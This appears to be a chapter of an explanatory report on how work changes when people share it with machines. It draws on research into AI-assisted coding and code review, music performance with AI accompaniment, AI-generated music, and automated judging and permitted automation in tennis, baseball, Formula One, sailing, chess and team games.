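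Company records cover far more work than these experiments. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a software company. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before it becomes part of the product. The company's technology chief had announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year.

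The company reached its target in ten months. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller requests.

AI's share of the increase is less certain. Using AI raised developers' output by a factor of about 1.5, compared with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell whether AI caused it. The company also had unusually good conditions, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In code from before 2022, adopting AI brought only a small gain, which could have been due to chance.

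The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise, which suggests that obvious faults did not become more common. But a company reverts a change only when somebody notices a problem, so this measure would miss hidden defects and code that works but is hard to modify.

### From code to software that people use

A pull request still needs more work before it becomes a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several steps of the process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own.

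| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step, from 180% more commits to 30% more releases. The doubling of pull requests at He and colleagues' company fits this pattern, because pull requests come between commits and releases. A company could double its pull requests and still release little more software.

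Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the O-ring idea, in which the parts of a job that people still do limit the value of the rest. They estimate how easily more machine output can make up for a lack of human effort, on a scale where zero means not at all. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort count equally, it corresponds to:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

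Both inputs and output start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. Any further gain has to come from more human effort, or from machines that take over some of the human steps.

### Is review the bottleneck?

Code review is an obvious candidate for the bottleneck. The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 20% to 30% more code, depending on the measure. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

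The firms did not produce significantly more pieces of finished work, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that each piece had become larger, which would have hidden a real gain.

He and colleagues' company dealt with the pressure differently. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the company turned to automated review. Applying the reported review rates to every 100 pull requests at the start gives a rough picture of the change:

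| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes received no human review. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated review coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84% by the end.

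Review was therefore a bottleneck that the company could ease by accepting less human checking. The study did not measure how many faults the automated reviewers miss, so it does not show whether this was worthwhile. Other projects have kept more human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

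Human reviewers also use AI. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used it to understand code changes or guide their review. This may expose them to the shared blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

Review can't explain the whole gap between the amount of code written and the number of releases. A team that publishes a new version every month will make twelve releases a year however much code it writes. Customers may also not want more software, in which case faster review would not increase its use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

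### Checks that miss the fault

Even when people review an agent's work, they may miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two more, it failed an automatic test, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the other two, it contained a defect that the test did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

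Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Nearly all of them did some checking of their own, and the researchers traced where it failed:

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
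| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in other ways. The biggest drop was between general and specific checking. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would probably not have exposed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what could go wrong with a bill.

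People who missed a defect usually didn't suspect they had. In 79% of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through the session did not make their confidence more accurate, although they fixed more defects afterwards (51% compared with 28%).

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that checking code depends on knowing how to write it, which beginners in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned more slowly with AI.

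Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is merely suggestive. People supervising other reliable machines behave similarly, although these participants were busy throughout and had no time limit.

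The experiment used artificial defects in short programs, and some were far harder to find than others. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but 8% in another. Several said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered. The 39% is therefore a poor guide to how many defects professionals would catch in a product they were responsible for. The finding about confidence is more worrying for employers, because a reviewer who feels sure has no reason to ask for help.

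### What a colleague adds

If one person checks poorly, an employer could add a second person instead of a better machine. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) compared these choices at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned 776 professionals (791 in the published version) to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI.

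People working alone with AI produced proposals as good as those from pairs without it. Orrell reports in *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI* that proposals from people working alone were 0.37 standard deviations better with AI than without it. For this kind of work, AI replaced the second person's contribution to the quality of the proposals, with half the labour.

A second person may contribute things that such a score leaves out. In a post also called *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, mentions shared expertise and social connections as well as better performance. Shared expertise can include unwritten facts. A colleague may remember that a customer rejected the same idea last year, and an AI without access to that conversation would lack that information. In the X-ray experiment, too, radiologists benefited from information the AI lacked, while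 a second analysis of the same picture did not help them on average.

He et al. point out that code review spreads knowledge through a team as well as finding defects. A programmer who reads and questions a change can repair it when its author is on holiday. If software approves the change, or a colleague approves it unread, the product may be just as good in the short term, but perhaps nobody else will know how the code works. If an AI agent wrote the code, even the programmer who submitted it may not understand it.

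## What changes when people perform together, as in music?

Music is one of the clearest examples of joint action, because each player's timing depends on everyone else's. A violinist has to respond to the other players during the performance, whereas a programmer can review a colleague's code the next morning.

### How two musicians keep time

Suppose two violinists play the same tune with a note every 300 milliseconds. If one waited to hear each of the other's notes before playing, that violinist would always be late, because people take well over a tenth of a second to react to a sound. Musicians therefore have to predict when the next note is due and start moving before they hear it.

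Their predictions are never perfect, so they also correct for small errors as they go. Wing, Endo and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization*, proposed a simple model of this. For two players it is:

time of a player's next note = time of their last note + planned interval − correction × how late the last note was compared with the partner's

If a violinist plays 40 milliseconds late and corrects by a quarter, the next note comes 10 milliseconds sooner than planned. The partner, who was 40 milliseconds early by the same comparison, may also wait 10 milliseconds longer. Leaving out random variation, the gap between them changes like this:

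| Who corrects, and by how much | First gap | Next note | Note after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player, by a quarter | 40 ms | 30 ms | 22.5 ms |
| Both players, by a quarter | 40 ms | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Both players, by half | 40 ms | 0 | 0 |
| Both players, by the full gap | 40 ms | 40 ms, the other way round | 40 ms |

In the last row, the players keep changing places, like two people in a corridor who both step aside in the same direction. The best correction is half the gap for each player in a duo, and a quarter of the gap with each other player in a quartet. Wing and colleagues measured two leading string quartets playing 48 notes of Haydn and found average corrections close to a quarter. One quartet adjusted more to its leader, while players in the other adjusted to one another more equally.

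Musicians respond to one another over longer stretches too. *Music Between Two Minds* (2026) analysed six duos who took turns improvising solos. When one player's rhythms were more surprising than usual for that player, the partner's next solo tended to be less surprising than usual. The correlation was modest (−0.23) but negative in all six duos.

### Singing with a person or a machine

In *Can a human sing with an unseen artificial partner?*, Nishiyama and Nonaka (2024) tested whether a machine's perfectly steady beat makes it an easy partner. Seven students with experience of singing in groups each sang two pop songs in unison with a voice in their headphones, five times with a human singer and five times with a software voice called VOCALOID. The software kept a constant tempo, while the human singer's tempo wavered slightly.

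The students synchronised better with the human singer than with the software, and the rise and fall of their voices matched hers more closely. They tended to sing slightly ahead of her but mostly followed the software. Nishiyama and Nonaka suggest that a human voice contains clues, such as breaths, to what the singer is about to do. But the experiment used only one human voice and one artificial voice, so the difference may be specific to those two recordings.

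Both voices were recordings, so neither could adjust to the students. In *Phase correction in violin ensemble performance*, Li, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested whether that matters by having nine amateur violinists play with an unseen duo. The accompaniment was always recorded, but the other violinist, who played the melody, was sometimes live and sometimes recorded. The researchers expected participants to correct more when the melody was recorded, because only they could then adjust. They found no significant difference, and the corrections averaged 0.20.

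One explanation is that the violinists often couldn't tell whether the melody player was live or recorded. They identified the player correctly in 60.5% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. They still rated the live player as a more helpful influence. The experiment tested nine amateurs who could not see their partners, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in how they corrected.

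### Why nobody can approve each note

A violinist playing a note every 300 milliseconds plays six notes in the 1.8 seconds that the drifting car took to reach the line. A musician who had to approve a machine's notes at that rate would make 200 decisions a minute while playing their own part. Taking over from the machine would be hardly easier, because the musician is already using both hands. The musician could check the machine's notes afterwards, but the audience would already have heard them.

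In a live performance, stopping to correct a mistake usually does more damage than the mistake. If a pianist plays a wrong chord, the singer carries on and most of the audience soon forgets it. Live music therefore does very badly on one of the six criteria for handing over a task, time to intervene, but well on another, the harm an error does. A band can let a machine play without supervising every note, which nobody could responsibly do with an untested autopilot.

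Musicians can also control what happens by choosing the key and tempo beforehand, rehearsing, and responding to an unexpected note by playing something that fits it. These methods work well only with a machine that responds in turn. *MazzikaAI* (2026) describes software that accompanies a musician playing in the Arabic maqam tradition. Two expert musicians tried it and found that the accompaniment kept its own tempo instead of following theirs, so they had to make all the corrections, as in the first row of the table.

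### Software that plans ahead

A system called ReaLJam gives the musician and the machine a way to anticipate each other. Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLJam*, describe how it adds chords to a melody that a person improvises on a keyboard:

1. The musician plays alone for eight beats, which gives the software some melody to work from.
2. The software predicts the next four beats of the melody and chooses chords to go with them. At 100 beats a minute, four beats last 2.4 seconds.
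3. The coming chords move down the screen towards a picture of a keyboard and sound when they reach it, so the musician can prepare for them.
4. The software keeps revising its plan as the musician plays, but it cannot change chords within a "commit" period that the musician sets.

Most new plans arrive from the server within a tenth of a second. If one is late, the program plays the chords it already has, so a slow connection does not leave a silence.

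With a commit period of four beats, the musician can rely on the chords on the screen, but the software can't respond to a change of melody for 2.4 seconds. Without a commit period, the software can respond sooner, but the chords often changed rapidly and unnaturally, and one musician complained that the software stepped on their toes.

Six experienced musicians each played ten 45-second performances with different settings. Afterwards they rated the system out of 5:

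| What they rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 4.3 |
| Musical interest | 3.5 |
| How well the chords adapted to the melody | 2.7 |
| Their own sense of control | 2.7 |

The musicians rated their enjoyment of playing with ReaLJam much higher than their sense of control over it. These ratings may be too high, because the researchers asked them to think of the moments when the system worked best. Several said that it ignored the structure of a song, such as the usual four-bar patterns. Most found the music more interesting when they couldn't see the coming chords, yet five of the six chose to see them in their final performance.

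### How much control players keep

In most live music systems, musicians control the machine by playing rather than by giving it instructions. *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) surveys 184 systems from research papers and online videos. In 65% of them, the software interprets what the musician plays and adapts to it, for example by following a change of key. Only 4% give the musician no control.

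The person usually leads as well. Users provide or guide the main musical material in 67% of the systems. The software only responds to the user in 60% of the systems, sometimes takes the initiative in 37%, and mainly leads in 3%. These figures describe the systems' design, and a musician may feel much less in control than the design suggests.

Two studies from November 2026 give contrasting accounts of what performers feel. For *CrowdForge*, Hopkins, Ma and colleagues (2026) staged two concerts, with 19 audience members in total, in which a guitarist and a DJ performed with AI-generated music. Before some sets, the audience voted on settings such as genre, tempo and the guitarist's tone. The software then generated tracks, the DJ chose among them, and the guitarist improvised over the result.

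The guitarist reported having almost no agency. Some of the audience had chosen extreme settings, partly to see whether the performers could cope. But the guitarist found it rewarding when the music came together, and said the odd combinations had prompted ideas they would never have considered otherwise. Audience members felt most influential when they changed the human guitarist's tone, the only musical setting that gave them a clear sense of agency. They were less interested in adjusting the effects on the machine's instruments.

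In *Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship*, Wang, Martin and colleagues (2026) report on five performances by two of the researchers, who had each built an AI instrument. One instrument tended to fall silent, so its player fed it bursts of noise. The other tended to wander, so its player kept tapping to steady it. During one sparse passage, one performer felt in tight control, while the other felt they had handed some control to the instruments. In the early performances, one felt in control when the sound was stable and the other when it was changing. By the last performance they had swapped views, although the instruments behaved as before.

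The difference between the two studies may have little to do with AI. The guitarist had to follow settings that strangers had chosen, while Wang and Martin were playing instruments they had designed and practised. Each study also relies on the accounts of just two performers, and Wang and Martin were judging their own work. The studies usefully describe what can happen, but they can't show how most musicians would feel.

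### Music that can be checked first

Composing and recording are much easier to supervise than performing in a concert. A producer can ask software for twenty versions of a bass line, reject nineteen and correct a wrong note in the one that remains, all before anyone else hears the music. This makes the work closer to programming or translation, except that checking is partly a matter of taste, so no test can settle whether a version is good.

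People now generate far more music with AI than anyone could check by ear. In July 2026, AI-generated tracks passed half of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer for the first time (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés par IA*). RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. If each lasts three minutes, one person would need more than six months of nonstop listening to hear a single day's tracks.

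Deezer therefore uses software to detect them. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October Deezer had excluded more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations, and that it planned to let users hide such music from their searches by the end of the year. However, the share of uploads is a poor measure of what people hear, since Belfiore reports that the new tracks have not had much effect on listening. Generating a song costs almost nothing, so people can upload thousands that nobody plays.

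Even so, many listeners have some of this music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports on a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries. Among those who use streaming services, 74% didn't think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's data indicate that 57% of people do. If the two groups are similar, at least 31% of users are mistaken.

That doesn't prove they couldn't hear the difference if they tried. In an earlier survey, from November 2025, Deezer reported that 97% of people failed a blind test with three tracks. But if passing meant classifying all three correctly, someone who guessed would fail 87.5% of the time. The result suggests that people are bad at telling the tracks apart, but it is less dramatic than it sounds.

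Musical training seems to affect how people judge some machine performances. In *Expressive Robotic Pianist*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to rank four recordings of *Für Elise*, two by human pianists and two by a robot hand running different software. The 24 trained pianists ranked both human recordings above the better robot recording. The other listeners showed no significant preference between the better robot recording and the human ones, although they ranked the robot lower on average. The experiment measured preference, so it does not show whether listeners could identify the robot. The robot also played alone from a score, so it did not have to adjust to other players.

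In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on AI music, including music made partly with AI, and 69% thought fully generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods. Deezer markets itself as a service that labels such music, so it has an interest in these results.

### Machines in the orchestra pit

Theatre musicians faced a similar threat long before software could compose. In 2010 the producers of a Broadway revival of *West Side Story* replaced five string players with a synthesiser. The New York musicians' union, Local 802, objected, but its contract guaranteed only a minimum number of players, and the show still had more.

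The union had fought over these minimums in 2003, when producers wanted to abolish them and prepared to run shows with "virtual orchestras", computers that played recorded samples of instruments while an operator tapped the beat to follow the conductor. The musicians went on strike, actors and stagehands refused to cross their picket lines, and most Broadway musicals closed for four days. The settlement kept the minimums but lowered them in the largest theatres from 24–26 players to 18 or 19.

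The hardest part of the work to automate was keeping time with the singers and the conductor. The computer could produce the sound of a whole section, but it needed an operator to keep it in time. In *West Side Story*, too, the producers kept most of the orchestra, so the remaining players could still follow the performance on stage. It is easier to cut some violinists from a group playing the same line than to cut a soloist, especially in a pit where the audience can barely see them.

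Designers of newer systems have paid little attention to such disputes. Kim and colleagues found that only ten of the 184 systems they surveyed came with any discussion of economic consequences. About half of those discussions mentioned that the system might replace musicians.

### When the labour is the product

In 1966 the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why live performance tends to become more expensive. In most industries, labour is a way to make something else, and customers don't mind if a factory uses less labour. Concert audiences come to hear the musicians play, so the labour is itself the product. A 45-minute quartet takes three hours of labour to perform, as it did when the composer was alive.

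Suppose a carpenter makes one chair an hour and both carpenters and musicians earn $30 an hour. The labour in a chair costs $30, and the quartet costs $90. Better tools then let the carpenter make two chairs an hour, and both wages double to $60. A chair still costs $30 in labour, but the quartet now costs $180. The musicians are as efficient as before, but their pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs or they will leave.

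Recording and amplification can greatly reduce the labour per listener, even though Baumol and Bowen were right that a quartet can't save labour by playing with two people or finishing in half the time. If a million people hear a recording of the quartet, those three hours of playing, plus some rehearsal and editing, serve all of them. Microphones and loudspeakers let a band play to 50,000 people in a stadium instead of 500 in a hall.

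The success of recordings also shows that most listeners don't need the musicians in the room. Yet people still pay far more for a concert ticket than for a recording. They are paying for things besides the sound, such as the occasion, the crowd and the sight of people doing something difficult. Baumol and Bowen's argument applies best to those parts of a performance.

A recording of a quartet still needed four people to play it, but generated music needs no players. The demand for labels on generated music suggests that many listeners care about this, but what people tell a pollster may differ from what they choose to play during dinner. Listeners may never have valued the players' labour much in background music.

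### Enjoying the work

Performers may also care about doing the work themselves. Many musicians would play for nothing, although economists usually treat work as something people do for pay. In *But I Like Doing This!* (2026), Gans models jobs in which people enjoy some tasks and give them extra, unpaid time. An arranger might spend all afternoon polishing the strings when the theatre would rather they checked the rest of the score.

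The employer can require a minimum time on each task but can't stop the arranger from spending more on the enjoyable one. Automating that task would prevent this, so employers in the model have a reason to automate the tasks people like, beyond any saving from the machine itself. Employers effectively pay for the extra time even when it is officially unpaid, because the total wage bill for the same division of time is the same either way. A salary that covers the whole job can remove the problem.

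A machine may make work less satisfying even if nobody uses it. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) considers people who value knowing that a result depends on them. They lose some of that satisfaction once a machine could plausibly do the job, and they may then want higher pay to stay, which makes the machine more attractive to the employer. A developer could profit by demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, since the demonstration makes human work less satisfying and therefore more expensive.

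Both models are theoretical and do not show how large these effects are. *Beyond Task Performance* (Kille, Robens and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about enjoyment, though in carpentry rather than music. In the experiment, 26 people drilled holes with a drill attached to a robot arm, which guided their hands with varying firmness. The researchers measured flow, the feeling of being absorbed in an activity that is going smoothly.

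| Help from the robot | Average flow score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 4.25 |
| Light | 5.23 |
| Medium | 5.06 |
| Firm | 4.40 |

People drilled at a more accurate angle with more guidance, but they felt less flow with firm guidance than with light guidance. Flow was also low without guidance, but that result is harder to interpret because people then had to carry most of the drill's weight as well. If musicians react similarly, the system that produces the fewest wrong notes may not be the one they most enjoy playing with.

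The loss of meaning that Gans describes should be smallest where people play mainly for the sake of playing. For decades, amateur choir singers have been able to hear better performances of their pieces on recordings, but they still go to rehearsals because a recording can't give them the experience of singing with other people. A professional who writes background music has more to lose, since the customer may care only about the finished track.

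## What does sport automate, and what does it forbid?

A sporting contest compares what people can do, so a machine that took over the playing would defeat its purpose. Automated judging doesn't, because the contest isn't meant to compare umpires, and a wrong call makes the result a less accurate comparison of the players. Many sports therefore automate some of the judging while limiting the machines that competitors may use.

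### Line calls at Wimbledon

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic line calling. Cameras film the ball from many angles, and software uses the images to calculate its path and where it lands. If the ball lands completely outside the line, a recorded voice calls "out" almost at once. The tournament used more than 450 cameras across 18 courts (RNZ, 2025).

The chair umpire still runs the match and has to make the call if the system doesn't. Noticing that the system has failed is difficult, because silence can mean either that the ball was in or that the system is off.

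BBC's *'Human error'* describes a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal in which operators accidentally turned off the tracking on part of one side of Centre Court for a game. The system missed three calls. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, made two of them himself, without knowing that the tracking was off. The third was a ball that Kartal hit long when Pavlyuchenkova was a point from winning the game. Helwerth stopped play, consulted the review official, as Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error* reports, and ordered the point replayed. Kartal won the point and then the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

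The rules required the umpire to make the call himself and to replay the point only if he couldn't tell where the ball had landed. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he had seen the ball land out. If so, he had the information and the authority to make the call, but still looked to the system for an answer.

Players could not force a correction. From 2007 to 2024 they could challenge a call and have it checked electronically, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), but the new system allowed no challenges. The club responded by removing operators' ability to turn off the tracking manually (KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech*). That prevents the same mistake but doesn't help an umpire notice a different failure.

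Reuters' *عطل تقني يوقف تصفيات ويمبلدون* (2026) reports that a fault in the system stopped play on every court during Wimbledon's qualifying rounds in June 2026, the second disruption that week. A tennis tournament at least has an easy fallback, since the players can wait.

### Balls and strikes

Major League Baseball kept its umpires and gave players a limited right to appeal to a machine. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge that call. The Automated Ball-Strike System then decides the call using Hawk-Eye, the tracking technology also used at Wimbledon.

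According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. The strike zone is as wide as home plate, 17 inches, and its top is at 53.5% of the batter's height, or about 98 centimetres for someone 1.83 metres tall.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, an average of 4.35 per game, and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59%, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers may do best because they are directly behind the plate.

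Players challenge only calls they doubt, so the 54% overturn rate on challenges overstates how often umpires are wrong overall. In the first three weeks, players challenged about 2.6% of ball and strike calls (CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*). That implies roughly 156 calls per game, of which the machine overturns two or three.

Many wrong calls therefore stand. In 2024, umpires ruled 10.9% of the called pitches in the strike zone to be balls, according to Newsday. If about a third of called pitches are in the zone, that is five or six missed strikes per game, not counting balls wrongly called strikes. The league accepts this, and its commissioner, Rob Manfred, has said it never promised to get every call right (Newsday (2026)).

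The success rate also depends on what players have to lose. A challenge is worth making if:

chance the umpire is wrong × value of correcting the call > chance the umpire is right × value of the challenge the team would lose

An unused challenge is worth a lot in the first inning and almost nothing at the end of the ninth, so players should try challenges they are less likely to win late in the game. A low success rate can therefore be a sign of good tactics. Players do seem to take more risks late. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) reports that, up to mid-June, teams with both challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning and 36% in the ninth.

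Blum (2026) reports in *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* that players won 71 of 121 challenges, or 59%, in the first two rounds of the playoffs. With so few challenges, chance could easily explain the rise from 54%.

The two sports leave their officials with quite different jobs:

| | Wimbledon, 2025 | Major League Baseball, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first call? | Machine | Umpire |
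| Who can appeal? | Nobody | Batter, pitcher or catcher |
| How much does the machine decide? | Nearly every line call | About 4 of 156 calls per game |
| What must the official do? | Notice if the machine fails, then make the call | Call every pitch |
| How much practice does the official get? | Little | About 156 calls per game |

Wimbledon's system probably makes fewer mistakes when it is working, but a breakdown does less harm in baseball, because the umpire can go on calling pitches as usual and the teams lose only their challenges. Baseball's system also relies on players to spot errors, and they are close to the action and care a great deal about the result.

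### What a race is meant to test

By 1993 the best Formula One cars had electronic systems that did part of the driving. Traction control cut the engine's power when the wheels began to spin, anti-lock brakes stopped them from locking, and active suspension kept the car level. The FIA, the sport's governing body, banned all three from 1994, partly to save money and partly to make the driver's skill matter more.

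A driver leaving a corner has to press the accelerator exactly as far as the tyres' grip allows. With traction control, the driver can press too hard and the software will keep the power within that limit. This is welcome in a family car, but in a race it removes one of the differences between a great driver and a good one.

Some critics of the ban argued that cars designed around these systems were harder to control without them. Two drivers died in crashes at the third race of 1994, though nobody has established that the ban caused either crash. The ban was also hard to enforce, because a team can hide traction control in the software that runs the engine. The FIA allowed traction control again in 2001, when it could not reliably detect cheating. It reinstated the ban in 2008, when every team had to use the same electronic control unit, which made the ban practical because compliance was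 now easy to check.

Solo ocean racing allows far more automation. In the Vendée Globe, sailors race alone around the world without stopping, which took the winner of the 2024–25 race almost 65 days. Nobody can steer continuously for that long, so an autopilot does most of the steering while the sailor naps, adjusts the sails, repairs the boat and plans the route. The race tests endurance, seamanship and judgement of the weather much more than steering.

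Sailing and Formula One each ban the help that would replace the skill the sport is meant to test. A sailor can run route-planning software on board but can't get help from other people, such as a route suggested by a meteorologist on land. In Formula One, engineers can advise the driver by radio, but software can't control wheelspin.

The same voyage can also test different skills under different rules. The Golden Globe Race sends solo sailors round the world in older types of boat, without electronic autopilots or satellite navigation. They use a mechanical wind vane to hold a course and a sextant to find their position. The winner of the 2022–23 race took 235 days, mostly because these older designs are much slower than modern boats.

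A boat still needs supervision when the rules allow an autopilot. Ships are supposed to keep a lookout at all times, which a lone sailor can't do while asleep. In January 2021 Boris Herrmann was in contention for a podium place in the Vendée Globe when his boat hit a fishing vessel about 90 nautical miles from the finish. He was asleep and reported that none of the alarms had sounded.

### When the machine outgrows its partner

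For decades, ordinary chess tournaments have forbidden players to consult a computer, while some other events have allowed it. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could use a computer. He hoped that people would supply the strategy and computers would prevent blunders.

For a while, chess players working with computers were stronger than computers alone. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their method of deciding which program to trust in each kind of position and which moves to have the computers examine more deeply.

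That advantage depended on chess programs having weaknesses that people could recognise, and the programs have since improved enormously. Chess ratings give an idea of what a gap in strength means:

weaker player's expected score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

In chess, a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect to score about 24 points from 100 games, and one rated 600 below can expect about 3. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, while lists of computer ratings put the best programs above 3,500. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the programs are clearly far stronger. A grandmaster who overrules one will usually make the move worse, just as people usually made judgments about hotel reviews worse when they overruled a more accurate AI.

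People and programs still compete together mainly in correspondence chess, where players may have days for each move. Its international federation allows computers, and well over 80% of games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. At a draw rate of 90%, a player with 16 games would have fewer than two decisive games on average, so one mistake could decide the title.

These draws suggest that people can rarely find a winning idea that the opponent's computer misses, but they don't prove that people add nothing. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a person who improved on the program's moves would have little chance to win. A person might also prevent a few losses. To measure the human contribution, researchers would have to test a person and program together against the same program alone, with equal computing time.

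Ordinary chess has thrived, even though a phone can beat the world champion. Its organisers have to work harder to keep computers out, because a strong player may need only one hint at the right moment. They search players for hidden devices and sometimes delay broadcasts of the moves.

### Replacing a teammate

A chess player can study a computer's suggestion before moving, but teammates in many sports have to coordinate while they are all moving. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) tested the effect of replacing a human teammate with a machine.

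Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024) reports that 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds of a Super Mario video game in which players have one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe. After six rounds, the game's own automated player replaced one member of some teams. Those teams then collected three fewer ingredients on average than teams that stayed together.

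The automated player was better at the game than the vast majority of people, so the loss must have come from how the team worked together. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people became worse at anticipating their partner's movements and bumped into other players more. The remaining person also collected less. An earlier Innovation Growth Lab summary of the research adds that people trusted their team less and put in less effort.

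Part of the loss may come from having a new partner of any kind, since the comparison was between teams that had changed and teams that had stayed together. The effect was largest in the short term, which would fit that explanation.

People's beliefs about a partner may also affect how well a team performs. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams that thought they had an AI member did worse than teams that knew all their members were human, even though a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI. The gap grew as the task became harder. Making the machine more skilful would not remove this effect.

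The results apply only loosely to team sport. The teams studied had played together for a few minutes, whereas a professional football team trains together for months and could also practise with a robot. In the Super Mario experiment, the machine did not harm the performance of highly skilled teams, perhaps because they already had routines that it could fit into. Professional teams would presumably be more like these skilled teams. But a football team has many more people to coordinate, and players can injure one another if they collide.

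The most useful lesson for a coach is that adding a better player can make a team worse if nobody can predict what that player will do.

### Robots that can compete

Until recently, few robots could play a fast sport well enough for it to matter whether sport should allow them. In April 2025, Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace won three of five matches against players who had trained about 20 hours a week for over ten years, according to heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. It could not yet outplay professionals.

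A year later it was. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports best-of-three matches against eight current or former ranked professionals between February and April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven of them. Four of the players faced it with external umpires present:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% |
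| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% |

All eight players were facing Ace for the first time, while its developers had trained it on shots from earlier matches. Professionals who played it regularly might find weaknesses. Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

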